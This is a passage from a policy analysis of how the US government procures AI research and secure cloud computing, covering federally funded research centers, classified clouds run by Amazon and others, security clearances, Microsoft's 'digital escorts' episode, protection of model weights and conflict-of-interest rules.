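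MITRE came out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose Lincoln Laboratory had designed a computerized air-defense network. The university did not want to manage the network's construction, so MITRE took over that work in 1958. It now operates six centers for sponsors that include the Pentagon and the agencies that handle aviation, taxes and health insurance. The centers' combined spending was about $2.4 billion.

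### Who does the government's thinking?

By the early 1960s, officials were worried about how much they had handed over to contractors. President Kennedy asked his budget director, David Bell, to lead a review, and Bell's group, which included Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, reported in April 1962. The group accepted that the government needed contractors for research, but warned that agencies were relying on them for judgments that officials should make themselves, such as which programs to pursue and whether the results were good. An agency that loses its own experts can no longer tell good advice from bad. The group wanted full-time officials to keep control of these decisions, and it recommended better pay and more interesting work for government scientists so that the officials would be competent to make them.

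The current rule reflects the same concern. Before setting up a center, an agency must ensure that the government has enough expertise to evaluate the center's work. This is awkward because an agency usually wants a center when it cannot hire enough experts.

The next dispute was over the fee that the Air Force paid Aerospace on top of reimbursing its costs. In 1965 a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee investigated the corporation and asked why a nonprofit with hardly any commercial risk needed a fee and how it spent the money. Defenders of such fees answer that a nonprofit has no shareholders to supply capital and must cover some necessary expenses that the government won't reimburse. Fees were still in dispute thirty years later, when GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1995) examined how Aerospace had used a $15.5 million fee for fiscal year 1993. Sponsoring agreements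 must now identify any earnings a center has retained and include a plan for using them.

### Objections to the centers

Critics complain that agencies rarely close a center. GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996) counted 39, nearly the same number as today. Homeland Security's three centers and the Commerce Department's one are all newer than that count, so some older centers have gone. Still, closure is unusual, and the periodic review is a weak check because the agency conducting it depends on the center. In 2009 NASA's inspector general found that NASA had not assessed possible competitors for running the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, although the regulation required it. In 2022 GAO found that the Pentagon office responsible for FFRDC policy did not receive yearly information on how well the centers performed. Gallo reports both findings, along with GAO's more favorable observation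 in 2008 that the Pentagon had begun to review its centers in more detail before renewing their contracts.

Defenders reply that a center exists to provide continuity. They argue that good researchers will not join an organization that may close in two years, and that staff who have followed a missile program for decades know things that officials on short postings never learned. This is a fair defense of long contracts, but it doesn't excuse an agency that skips the comparison with other sources.

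The second complaint is about competition. A 1984 law lets agencies give work to FFRDCs without inviting other bids. In the 1990s a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the lack of competition for much of this work was unjustified. Senior officials who used the centers objected, and the board attached the Pentagon's comments to the report because of what its chairman called "unusually strong adverse reactions" (Defense Science Board 1996). Their objections are some evidence that the centers were useful, though officials would also want to keep the convenience of ordering work without a competition.

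The Professional Services Council, a trade association whose members would win the work, has argued that private firms are now at least as good at systems engineering as the FFRDCs. The Defense Business Board, another advisory panel, has less at stake and partly agrees. It wrote in 2016 that for-profit firms could provide most of the technical services once available only from an FFRDC, but that the Pentagon often still had sound reasons to choose a center, including concerns about conflicts of interest and access to competitors' confidential information. The case for the exemption is therefore strongest where the center judges or coordinates rival suppliers, and much weaker for routine engineering.

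Centers also tend to spread into new fields. MITRE, for example, grew from air defense into health insurance, although it did so through separate centers with separate sponsors. Congress has tried to restrain the Pentagon's centers by limiting the staff time they may spend on Pentagon work each year and, every year since 1993, by forbidding the Pentagon to establish new ones. The staff limit does not cover the centers' work for other agencies. Pentagon officials told GAO that demand far exceeded the limit and that they had to postpone projects. The Energy Department requires an in-depth review when outside work at one of its science laboratories exceeds 20 percent of the operating budget. A broad mission lets an agency with a new problem use experts who already hold clearances, but it makes the required comparison with private firms harder.

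### A proposed national AI laboratory

The Pentagon's ban on new centers does not apply to the Commerce Department. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes creating an FFRDC for AI there. The federation, a policy research group, wants the laboratory to develop reliable ways to measure what AI models can do, turn them into international standards, look for security flaws in American and foreign models, and advise on export controls. The laboratory would do both long-term research and quick assessments of new models. Most of this work would be unclassified, but some staff might need clearances, for example to test whether a model can reveal particular secrets.

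The Commerce Department is a reasonable sponsor because it already houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, and because nearly two-fifths of the recommendations in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan involve it. The main argument for an outside laboratory is hiring. According to the federation, new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the pay cap for most federal employees, and senior researchers receive five times the cap or more. A contractor would be free of federal pay limits but probably could not match the companies' pay, so the federation is also counting on researchers who want to publish and to study basic questions that their employers neglect.

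The smaller version of the proposal would employ dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, roughly like the cybersecurity center that MITRE runs for Commerce. The federation compares the full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, a Pentagon FFRDC with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Neither budget would cover training frontier models, since the federation estimates that an industry-scale model costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The laboratory would instead experiment on models that companies had already trained and build small ones of its own. It would spend millions of dollars a year buying computing or renting it from a cloud company.

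The federation wants the laboratory established within two years. That is feasible by past standards, since Commerce took 17 months to set up the cybersecurity center, from the first public notice in April 2013 to the contract award in September 2014. The rewritten regulation also shortens the process slightly. The federation's plan allows for the three public notices over 90 days that the old text required, but the new text requires only one notice, at least 90 days before the contract.

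The plan needs more work on government expertise and access to models. The federation says CAISI would meet the requirement for government expertise by evaluating the laboratory's work, but it also says federal hiring rules keep CAISI from recruiting quickly or paying competitively. These claims are compatible if evaluating research takes fewer experts than doing it, but CAISI would still have to retain those experts. FFRDC status allows the government to share suppliers' data with the laboratory, but it does not oblige a developer to hand over a model, so the laboratory would face the same obstacle as a government inspector.

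### Could a frontier AI company run it?

Suppose Commerce accepted the proposal and a company that sells frontier models offered to operate the laboratory. The offer would be attractive because the company would already have the researchers and computing, and could start in weeks.

The regulation does not exclude AI companies as a type of operator. An industrial firm may run a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) through an autonomous organization or a separate unit of the parent company. A subsidiary of Honeywell runs Sandia, and a subsidiary of the defense contractor Leidos runs a national cancer laboratory in Frederick, Maryland, that spent $894 million in fiscal year 2024. An AI company could set up a similar subsidiary with its own managers, staff and records.

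The requirement of an unmet need is harder to satisfy. Commerce would have to verify that existing sources could not do the work as effectively, but a company that already tests models and sells access to them is an existing source. Commerce can buy the company's engineering skill under an ordinary contract. Neither that contract nor making the company the center's operator would give Commerce a disinterested opinion of the company's products.

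Privileged access would cause more trouble, because the laboratory would need unreleased models, safety records and details of security flaws from every important developer to do its job. The operator would be forbidden to exploit this material commercially and could isolate the subsidiary's computers and files, but what researchers learned would be harder to contain. A researcher who learned how a rival had solved a training problem would still know it after returning to the parent company. Rivals would be aware of this, and some would refuse to cooperate, leaving the laboratory to study mainly its owner's models.

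The ban on competing would hardly affect the company, because it exempts the parent. The laboratory could not bid against other firms for federal work, but the company could keep selling its models to every federal agency, and standards its own subsidiary had helped write could help it make those sales. This exemption does little harm when the parent's business is far removed from the center's research, as with Leidos, which does not sell competing cancer drugs. An AI company, however, would be selling the technology its center was supposed to assess.

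For that reason the company would fail the condition on conflicts of interest. For an ordinary contract, officials can often accept a plan to reduce a conflict, but the FFRDC text has no such option and requires the sponsor to ensure that the center "remains free" of conflicts. A lenient official might argue that a separate subsidiary meets this standard, as Honeywell's does at Sandia, but the argument is weak when one of the subsidiary's main tasks is to compare its parent's product with competitors' products and its researchers may own shares in the parent.

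Disclosure would also be incomplete. The operator has to disclose the center's affairs "as an FFRDC", which would probably not cover how the parent trained its models or the results of the parent's own safety tests, even if the center's conclusions depended on that information. When the agreement ended, Commerce might keep little more than the laboratory's reports, unless the contract gave it rights to the parent's chips and weights. The regulation requires only that the parties settle ownership in advance. It also forbids quantity production without specific legislation. The drafters evidently had factories in mind, but a laboratory that supplied a model to agencies as a routine service might still exceed its authority.

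The company could therefore meet the formal conditions, but it should not qualify to run a laboratory that tests models, sets standards or advises on purchases. A narrower center, such as one that adapts models for fusion research, would raise fewer conflicts of interest, but an ordinary contract would probably work just as well.

The Air Force moved missile engineering away from Ramo-Wooldridge even though the company had agreed not to build the hardware. In August 1996 Science Applications International Corp., a large for-profit contractor, announced plans to merge with Aerospace, but Pentagon officials stopped the deal because they judged it contrary to the national interest (Washington Technology, 1997). They valued Aerospace for its impartial analysis, which would have been worth less under an owner that competed for Pentagon contracts.

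### A nonprofit on rented machines

Commerce could instead choose an independent nonprofit and let it rent the company's computing. The federation favors a university or nonprofit as the operator and notes that several nonprofits already specialize in measuring AI. Such an operator would have no model to sell and could pass the conflict test, provided the company did not appoint its directors, fund its other work or promise its staff jobs.

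The company would then be an ordinary supplier, outside the FFRDC's duties of objectivity and disclosure, but it would still have influence over the laboratory. It could raise the rent, give the laboratory's jobs low priority or decline to renew the lease. It might also learn from the laboratory's activity, such as which models it was testing and how intensively. A rival would be taking a risk if it allowed its model weights onto those machines. Renting from a cloud company that does not sell models would help, but most of the biggest cloud companies either build frontier models or own part of a firm that does.

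For the work in the federation's plan, the laboratory could avoid much of this by owning a modest cluster. Testing finished models costs far less than training them, and the laboratory's own machines could hold weights from several developers and, with the right approvals, classified data. It would need to rent computing only for occasional large experiments, which it could divide among suppliers or restrict to public models. The sponsoring agreement could give Commerce title to the cluster so that a new operator could take it over.

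## Commercial clouds built for secret data

Since 2014, American intelligence agencies have done secret work on computers owned by Amazon, under a contract the CIA signed in February 2013. The company supplies the machines and engineers, and officials decide which buildings, people and software may handle the data. Later secure clouds have mostly kept this arrangement. Officials need to know how a company operates to make these decisions well, but for nearly a decade senior Pentagon officials did not know that Microsoft engineers in China were helping to maintain some of their department's cloud systems.

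### The CIA's private cloud

In June 2012 the CIA asked cloud companies for bids to install and run a copy of their public cloud on government premises. The contract's ceiling was $600 million over a base period of about five years, according to GAO's *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), and options could extend it to ten. Press reports often describe the same sum as covering the full ten years.

The intelligence agencies could afford to build a cloud themselves, but a former intelligence official said in Nextgov's *Daring Deal* (2014) that they chose to "buy innovation" to keep pace with commercial technology. Amazon had made more than 200 small improvements to its cloud in the previous year, and the CIA could adopt new ones as they appeared.

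The government provided the premises, and Amazon owned and maintained the hardware. Seventeen intelligence agencies shared the service and paid for what they used. Each agency managed its own data and applications, and those that bought only the most basic service also managed the operating system. Amazon's engineers therefore looked after the physical machines that held highly classified intelligence, a year after Edward Snowden, an employee of another contractor, had copied and leaked such material. To guard against insiders, the CIA relied on logging everything users did and limiting each user to the information they were permitted to see.

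The CIA chose Amazon over IBM mainly for its technology, even though it estimated that Amazon's offer would cost $148 million and IBM's $94 million. IBM had put its own cost at $65 million, which the CIA corrected upward. In its final proposal, IBM seemed to admit that its public cloud could not automatically add capacity for applications the agencies had written themselves.

IBM protested to GAO, which audits agencies and also hears complaints about federal contracts. In June 2013 GAO upheld two of IBM's complaints. The CIA had adjusted IBM's price for one test scenario without knowing how much work Amazon's price covered, so it had not compared the two fairly. It had also relaxed a security term for Amazon alone. Bidders had to certify that all the software they provided would be free of viruses, but in negotiations after the selection, the CIA let Amazon certify only the software it had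 developed itself.

The CIA prepared to reopen the competition, as GAO had recommended, and Amazon sued to stop it. Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims ruled for Amazon in October 2013, in *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States* (2013). He found that IBM had no chance of winning, so neither error had harmed it, and he considered the virus clause redundant. He also concluded that IBM had underpriced the test scenario to give itself grounds for a protest if it lost. IBM denied this. The CIA's ratings of the two bids support his view that IBM would have lost anyway. Still, the change to the virus clause became known only because IBM protested its loss.

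### From one supplier to several

In November 2020 the CIA awarded the successor contract to Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle. The five compete for individual orders over 15 years, and procurement documents put the total at "tens of billions" of dollars, according to Washington Technology's *CIA makes awards for intelligence community's next massive cloud contract* (2020). This gives agencies alternative suppliers and some bargaining power. At first there was little competition for the most sensitive work, because only Amazon had approval to host data at every level up to Top Secret. The other four could bid, but they still had to build secure regions and get them approved.

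The Pentagon made a similar change in December 2022, when it signed contracts worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Their estimated completion date was June 2028 (Fortune, 2022). The contracts replaced JEDI, a single-supplier project that the Pentagon had canceled after a long legal fight. They cover unclassified, Secret and Top Secret work, and let military units deal directly with the cloud companies instead of through a reseller, as Lopez reported in *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability* (2022).

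Military units have used it heavily. MeriTalk reported more than $3.9 billion in orders, and by 2026 units had placed over 200 orders, most of them for Secret data or the most sensitive unclassified data. Orders take an average of 45 business days to award, according to AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* (2026). Building its own secure data center would take a unit years.

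The Pentagon's IT agency, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), is still seeking bids for the next version. It asked large American cloud companies for offers by October 6, 2026, on a contract worth up to $21.6 billion over ten years, according to *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* (Edwards, 2026). Suppliers would have to let the Pentagon move data and applications out in standard formats, which matters because having a second supplier is of little use if switching is too expensive.

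Amazon has extended its lead. On June 30, 2026, the NNSA (2026) announced a cloud built with Amazon for nuclear information classified Secret. It is the first cloud authorized to process such data across all the agency's laboratories and plants, and it will run some of the weapons program's first AI work under the Genesis Mission. The same week, Amazon opened one of its Secret regions to cleared defense contractors, who can now build and test software there, according to Mitchell in *AWS launches Secret-West cloud for defence contractors* (2026). It also offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits, as Konkel reported in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026). The credits save agencies money at first, but they may also make it harder to leave Amazon, because software built on one company's cloud is usually expensive to move.

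### Plans for secret AI capacity

Most of these clouds were designed for storage and ordinary computing, and frontier AI needs far more chips and power. In November 2025 Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for its government customers, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. That capacity is about 37 times the peak power of El Capitan, the weapons program's supercomputer at Livermore, and more than the New Carlisle campus can draw.

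Amazon's $50 billion announcement was an investment plan, and no government order of similar size came with it. The sum is more than twice the ceiling of the Pentagon's next joint contract, which Amazon would have to share with rivals. Amazon expected to break ground in 2026. It has not said how it will divide the planned 1.3 gigawatts among its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions. GovCloud handles sensitive but unclassified data, so the capacity available for classified work may be much smaller than the total.

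CoreWeave and Leidos have agreed on even less, having announced their plan in July 2026 before signing definitive agreements. Leidos would handle cyber operations, accreditation and delivery to the agencies (CoreWeave, 2026). The companies want to let agencies train, adapt and run models on secret data, and to provide simulated networks for practicing cyberattacks and defense. They have announced no site, price, customer or date, and the amount of computing will depend on "federal appropriation priorities", which means Congress has to provide the money first.

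CoreWeave has a commercial reason to want federal work, even if it is small. The company depends on a few very large customers, including Meta, which has committed $21 billion, and The Next Web describes the federal business as a way to spread that risk. CoreWeave is attractive to the government because it specializes in AI chips, though the bigger cloud companies are several years ahead in getting approval to use theirs.

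### How a data center becomes fit for secret work

A company that wants to hold classified information needs a facility clearance, the government's finding that the company can be trusted with it. An agency or an already cleared company must sponsor the applicant and show that it needs classified information for a particular contract. This makes entry hard for newcomers, since a company without a clearance is less likely to win the contract that would justify one. Many therefore start by partnering with an established contractor.

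The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles most clearances for companies and their staff, then examines the company. The chief executive, the head of the board and the officials responsible for security must obtain personal clearances at the same level. Other directors usually do not need clearances if the board formally excludes them from classified information, but they may then be unable to find out what part of the company's business is doing.

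The company must also disclose any foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). This includes foreign shareholders with 5 percent or more of its stock, foreign directors, large foreign debts, and foreign customers that provide 5 percent or more of its revenue. A company with a foreign investor can still get a clearance, but the government may require it to limit what the investor can do. For a small stake, a board resolution denying the investor access to secrets may be enough. A foreign owner with effective control may have to put government-approved American directors in charge of the cleared business and give up nearly all say in how they run it.

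These rules matter to AI developers because many have raised money abroad to cover the high cost of training models. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, held about 11 percent of OpenAI at the end of 2025. A stake of that size is manageable when the investor is from an allied country, but the government would want to know what rights came with it. If a developer rents its computing, officials also have to look at the company that owns the machines.

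The building needs separate approval. Work with the most sensitive intelligence must take place in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility. Before construction starts, the government approves a security plan that covers walls, doors, alarms, visitors and, where necessary, shielding against electronic signals. An official inspects the finished rooms before anyone brings classified material into them. Building a data hall to these standards is easier than converting an existing one, because hundreds of cables and pipes pass through an ordinary hall's walls and many outside technicians come and go.

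The Pentagon also assigns each cloud service an impact level, which determines how sensitive its data may be. Level 2 covers public and other low-risk information. Level 4 covers unclassified information that the law requires agencies to protect, and level 5 covers the more sensitive part of it, along with unclassified national security systems. Level 6 covers data classified Secret. A level 6 service must run on machines reserved for classified work and connect only to the government's secret networks, whereas a level 5 service may have some connection to ordinary networks. The Pentagon dropped levels 1 and 3 when it simplified the scale, and Top Secret data falls under separate rules.

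Once the people, rooms and machines are in place, the company documents its security controls and an assessor tests them. If DISA is satisfied, it gives the service a provisional authorization. Each agency that wants to use the service must then issue its own authorization to operate, in which a named official accepts the remaining risk for that agency's system. Both decisions cover the system's security, so somebody else has to test for models that give wrong answers or ignore instructions, which an authorized cloud may still run.

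After approval, the company must keep scanning for weaknesses, fix them by set deadlines, report incidents and be assessed every year. It must also get approval for significant changes, so new services usually reach secret regions later than commercial ones. This delay matters more for AI than for databases or email, because a model may be out of date within months. But if officials waived the review to get new models faster, they would be running unreviewed software alongside their most sensitive data.

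### Waiting for clearances

Every engineer who works inside such a region needs a personal clearance. Applicants fill in a long questionnaire about their past, finances and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers and may interview people who know the applicant. Officials then decide each case under 13 guidelines, two of which concern foreign ties. In early 2025, the fastest 90% of cases took an average of about eight months for a first Top Secret clearance and about four and a half months for Secret. Applicants who have lived abroad or have close relatives there are more likely to be among the slowest 10%. The government has reduced its backlog since then.

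An interim clearance can let some people start Secret work earlier, though agencies rarely accept one for sensitive intelligence work. A company can also hire people who already have clearances, but few of them have trained frontier models, and other contractors also want to hire them. A leading developer may release several new models in eight months.

Citizenship is a harder limit than time, because only US citizens can hold a clearance. The government sometimes gives a foreigner with rare skills limited access to particular information, but never to Top Secret material. The think tank MacroPolo studied leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 and found that 38 percent had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and many of these researchers have since become citizens, which makes them eligible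 for clearances. But some will have parents in China, and an adjudicator has to consider whether a foreign government could put pressure on them.

An AI company is therefore likely to end up with a small cleared team that runs the model for the government and a much larger uncleared team that built it. This works as long as the model behaves as expected. If a fault arises that only the builders understand, the cleared engineers must either describe it to them without revealing any secrets or fix it alone. Microsoft handled a similar problem badly with its cloud for the Pentagon, although the data there was not classified.

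### Microsoft's digital escorts

The Pentagon requires people who handle its sensitive cloud data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents. Many of Microsoft's engineers were in India, China and Europe. When Microsoft was seeking government business in the mid-2010s, Pentagon officials suggested it might hire Americans to maintain the federal cloud. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who negotiated with them, told the investigative newsroom ProPublica that this would have made the service too expensive. Microsoft instead hired Americans with clearances, whom it called "digital escorts", to act as intermediaries between the foreign engineers and the government's systems.

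An engineer in China who needed to fix something in the federal cloud would file a request, and an escort in the United States would pick it up. On a video call, the engineer briefly explained the task and sent the commands, which the escort copied into the cloud. One staffing company, Insight Global, had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of these exchanges a month. It advertised the job at pay starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a Secret clearance, technical skills were only "highly preferred", and many of the escorts were former soldiers who knew little about programming.

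The systems held data at impact levels 4 and 5, including material that directly supports military operations. The arrangement was possible only because they were not air-gapped. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on it, said an escort provided "a recording and a witness" but would have no idea if a harmless-sounding repair script did something malicious.

Microsoft said the foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data, and that it trained the escorts and reviewed requests internally. A former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the scheme thought that detailed logs and other safeguards left very little risk. Nobody has shown publicly that a Chinese engineer used the system to spy. But an escort who couldn't understand the commands couldn't rule it out, and Chinese law gives the state wide powers to demand help from its citizens. According to ProPublica,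 several people involved warned Microsoft about the danger, but the company went ahead.

The arrangement formally complied with the rule, which required the person at the keyboard to be an American with a clearance but did not require that person to understand what they were typing. Federal guidelines for ordinary maintenance visits call for escorts who are "technically qualified", but neither Microsoft nor its assessor seems to have applied that standard to people working in the cloud.

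Microsoft also gave officials incomplete information about the escorts. The security plan it submitted to the Pentagon in February 2025 mentioned them about two-thirds of the way through a 125-page document. It said that screened operators would accompany "non-screened personnel", but ProPublica, which obtained a copy, found that it did not say some of those personnel were foreigners working in China. The plan also did not say that the escorts might work for a staffing company. DISA accepted it. Microsoft maintains that it disclosed the practice, but the plan disclosed only the use of escorts, not the involvement of foreign workers in China.

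An outside assessor might have noticed the gap. Under federal rules, companies hire and pay their own assessors. Microsoft used Kratos and demonstrated the escort process to it, but not to federal officials. A former Microsoft employee said the company was paying for the outcome it wanted. Kratos "vehemently" rejected that, pointing to its accreditation by an independent body. There is no proof that payment influenced its findings. The more serious weakness is that an assessor checks whether a company has described its controls accurately, and the controls in Microsoft's plan existed. John Sherman, a former Pentagon chief information officer, blamed officials' failure to ask "the perfect question", but watching the escorts work for a day would have been more useful.

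Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon systems in July 2025, the month the story became public. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain those systems, ProPublica reported. In August he ordered an outside audit of the escort program and an investigation into, among other things, whether the engineers had left anything harmful in the code. ProPublica could not establish who would carry out the audit.

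The rules issued in September were narrower than Hegseth's first statement. They ban personnel from adversarial countries but still let engineers from other foreign countries work under escort. Escorts must now be qualified in the technology they supervise, ProPublica reported, and companies must log who gave each command, who entered it and where the foreign engineer came from. Congress wrote the ban on staff based in China and other adversarial countries into law that December. Requiring qualified escorts is the most useful change, although it removes much of the savings that made escorts attractive. According to ProPublica, Microsoft had used similar escorts in a separate cloud for civilian agencies, including the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers. Pentagon rules do not apply to those systems.

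An air-gapped region would have stopped an engineer in China from taking part in a live repair, but it would not have removed the engineer's code. Secret clouds are largely copies of commercial ones, so people without clearances, many of them abroad, write much of the software that runs inside. Crowley had made this point when he asked an official whether only Americans had worked on another supplier's product, and the official could not say. He was trying to win approval for foreign staff, but his argument is also a good reason for the government to examine software before it enters an air-gapped region.

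### Protecting the model itself

The clearance system protects the government's information, but a frontier model's weights belong to the company that developed it. The weights are valuable enough for foreign intelligence services to steal even if they have never been exposed to secret data. A thief with a copy could run the model without paying for its training and could remove its safeguards.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 ways an attacker might obtain a model's weights, such as bribing an employee or tampering with hardware before delivery. They also proposed five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker a developer could expect to stop.

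| Security level | Attacker | Rough resources behind the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or company insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading intelligence service on a routine operation | A hundred people, one year, up to $10 million |
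| 5 | Leading intelligence service on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The Pentagon's impact levels describe how sensitive the data in a cloud is, while RAND's levels describe how hard it would be to steal a model. A company's cloud can therefore be at impact level 5 even if the company is far below RAND's level 5.

Nevo and colleagues thought that level 5 would take at least five years to reach and would probably require government help. One reason is that much of what intelligence agencies know about how foreign services break into systems is classified. The agencies can also investigate job applicants more thoroughly than a private employer is allowed to. To test its defenses, a company would ideally have them attacked by people with a state's skills, but most of those people work for states. A developer that kept its weights on isolated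 machines would also find it slower and more expensive to serve customers, and competitors that took fewer precautions could undercut it.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, supports this case. It draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from companies, government and elsewhere, and finds that developers face threats from states that "exceed what any single company can address alone". It proposes that governments share classified warnings with developers, pay for protection that makes no commercial sense for developers to buy, and help to vet staff. Nevo is a senior author of this paper too, so it isn't independent confirmation, and several of the other authors disclose that they work for a firm that sells security testing to AI companies. But the argument about cost doesn't depend on their judgment, because no company can be expected to outspend an intelligence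 service that is prepared to put $1 billion into one theft.

Secure government clouds could provide part of what level 5 requires, since they already have guarded buildings, cleared staff and isolated networks. But they protect only the copy of a model stored inside them. If a developer gives an agency a model in a Top Secret region and sells the same model to the public from an ordinary data center, a thief will target the copy in the ordinary data center. To protect the weights properly, the government would have to help secure the company's main business, including the clusters where it trains its models. The company might have to give up something in return, such as some control over whom it hires and where it sells.

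### Australia's single supplier

On July 4, 2024, the Australian government announced a Top Secret cloud that Amazon would build for its defense and intelligence agencies. Australia expected to invest at least A$2 billion (about US$1.3 billion at the time) over a decade. An Australian subsidiary of Amazon would build three data centers at undisclosed locations, and the system was due to be in use by 2027. The Australian Signals Directorate, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's networks, leads the project.

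The arrangement resembles the CIA's 2013 contract, in which one American company supplied a cloud reserved for one country's secrets. By 2024 the CIA and the Pentagon had both moved to several suppliers, but Australia began with one. Its smaller budget is a fair reason, since each additional supplier would have to build and staff its own isolated sites, and Australia may not have enough secret work to fill them. Australian officials also wanted to exchange intelligence more easily with the United States, whose agencies have used Amazon's cloud for years.

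Australia depends on an American company, Amazon, to a degree that US rules would treat as a problem if the roles were reversed. If an Australian parent owned a company that held American secrets, the US government would limit the parent's influence and might insist on American directors. Amazon's use of a local subsidiary with cleared staff in Australian buildings reduces the risk, since its managers in Seattle need not have access to the data. But Amazon still develops the software and decides how the service changes, and a 2018 US law lets American authorities demand data that American companies control abroad. Encryption with keys that only the Australian government holds would protect against such a demand better than the subsidiary's legal form does.

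The two governments are close allies, so Australia may reasonably think such a demand unlikely. A commercial dispute is easier to imagine. The American agencies can threaten to send their next order to Microsoft or Google, but Australia would have to pay one of them to build another Top Secret cloud before it could switch.

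## Conflicts of interest: the JEDI contract and executives in uniform

Most people who understand frontier AI either work for the companies that sell it, own shares in them or might want a job there. A government that needs their advice has to manage those conflicts of interest. American law has one set of rules for companies and another for individual officials. Neither covers the government's own interests when it owns part of a supplier or collects rent from one.

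### Rules for companies

Bid protest decisions have long distinguished three kinds of organizational conflict of interest, and in December 2022 Congress told the FAR Council to define them in the federal purchasing rules. In January 2025, the Pentagon and two other agencies proposed definitions in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025).

Biased ground rules arise when a company's work on one government contract influences the requirements or selection criteria for another. Suppose the Pentagon pays an AI developer to help write the requirements for a model that will run on its secret networks. The developer could include a feature that only its own model has, perhaps without meaning to favor itself.

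Unequal access to information means the government has given one bidder useful information that the others lack. For example, a developer running a trial on an intelligence agency's network might see how rival models scored there. The developer may still use what it learned about doing the job well, because experience alone is not a conflict.

Impaired objectivity means a company's financial or other interests could keep it from giving impartial advice. An agency would face this problem if it asked a cloud company that owned part of an AI developer to recommend an AI model.

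The remedy depends on the kind of conflict. A firewall between employees who hold sensitive information and those who write the bid can deal with unequal access to information, but it does little about a company's incentive to praise its own product. If a company has helped write the requirements for a contract, the agency can bar it from competing for that contract. The 2025 proposal would also let contracting officers accept some risk of biased advice when the benefit of hiring the company outweighs it, and agency heads could waive the conflict-of-interest rules altogether. An agency in a hurry to get a frontier model might use these options often. Federally funded research centers are more restricted, because they may not use their privileged access to compete with private firms.

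The proposal would also exempt subcontractors that supply commercial products or services from its contract clauses. AI developers often reach classified networks through another company, as Anthropic first did through the data-analysis company Palantir, so they could fall outside the clauses. The main contractor would still have to disclose its own conflicts.

In April 2025, three months after the agencies published the proposal, President Trump ordered the rewrite of the rulebook that also shortened the terms for research centers. The organizational conflict rules have traditionally been in Part 9, which the FAR Council left out of its first package of permanent rules, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026). The package did include Part 3, where the 2025 proposal would have moved the rules, but Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO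 Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process for Contractors' Proprietary Information* (2026) describes that part as covering improper business practices and personal conflicts. In June 2026 the White House budget office said two more packages would follow (OMB 2026). The three categories should survive the rewrite because Congress named them in the 2022 law. Details such as when an officer may accept a risk are less certain to survive.

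### Rules for officials

Section 208 of the federal criminal code forbids executive branch officials to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would affect their own finances. The ban also applies if the matter would affect the finances of a spouse, a minor child, an outside employer or any company the official is negotiating with for a job. A particular matter focuses on specific parties or on a small, identifiable group, so a contract qualifies but a broad policy usually doesn't. A willful violation can bring up to five years in prison.

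An official with a conflict normally stays out of the matter (recusal) or sells the asset. The person who appointed the official can instead grant a written waiver in advance, after finding that the interest is so small that it is unlikely to affect the official's work. The Office of Government Ethics, which sets ethics rules for the executive branch, has also long exempted holdings of up to $15,000 in publicly traded shares.

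Army Undersecretary Michael Obadal bought between $1,001 and $15,000 of SpaceX stock on the day the company went public in June 2026, according to an ethics filing reported in *Army leader is personally investing money in this defense contractor* (Levinthal, 2026). An Army spokesman said Obadal had used an ordinary brokerage account, like any member of the public. SpaceX does billions of dollars of business with the Pentagon but has no Army contracts. If that purchase was his whole stake in the company, it was small enough for the exemption.

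Agencies can also appoint special government employees, who serve for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period, with or without pay. This lets the government use experts who won't give up their private jobs and salaries. Some ethics rules are looser for them, but Section 208 still applies. If they sit on a federal advisory committee, the appointing official can waive that section after certifying that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict.

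Elon Musk had this status in 2025, when he was advising Trump on cutting the government and also running SpaceX. After Reuters reported that SpaceX was a frontrunner to build part of Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, lawmakers cited Section 208 in a letter published by Representative Casar's office.

The Section 208 ban does not apply to the president or vice president, and it does not cover the finances of officials' adult children. In July 2026 the Washington Post reported that Trump's sons were investing heavily in defense technology while his administration was spending heavily on it. Elizabeth Warren and other senators had repeatedly asked the Pentagon and the White House to explain the criteria and ethics obligations behind awards to companies with ties to the family. They had not received an explanation by August, according to her office's *Letter to DoD IG re Corruption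 in Pentagon Awards Process* (2026). The lack of an answer doesn't prove that anyone steered a contract, and Section 208 would not require an explanation.

### JEDI

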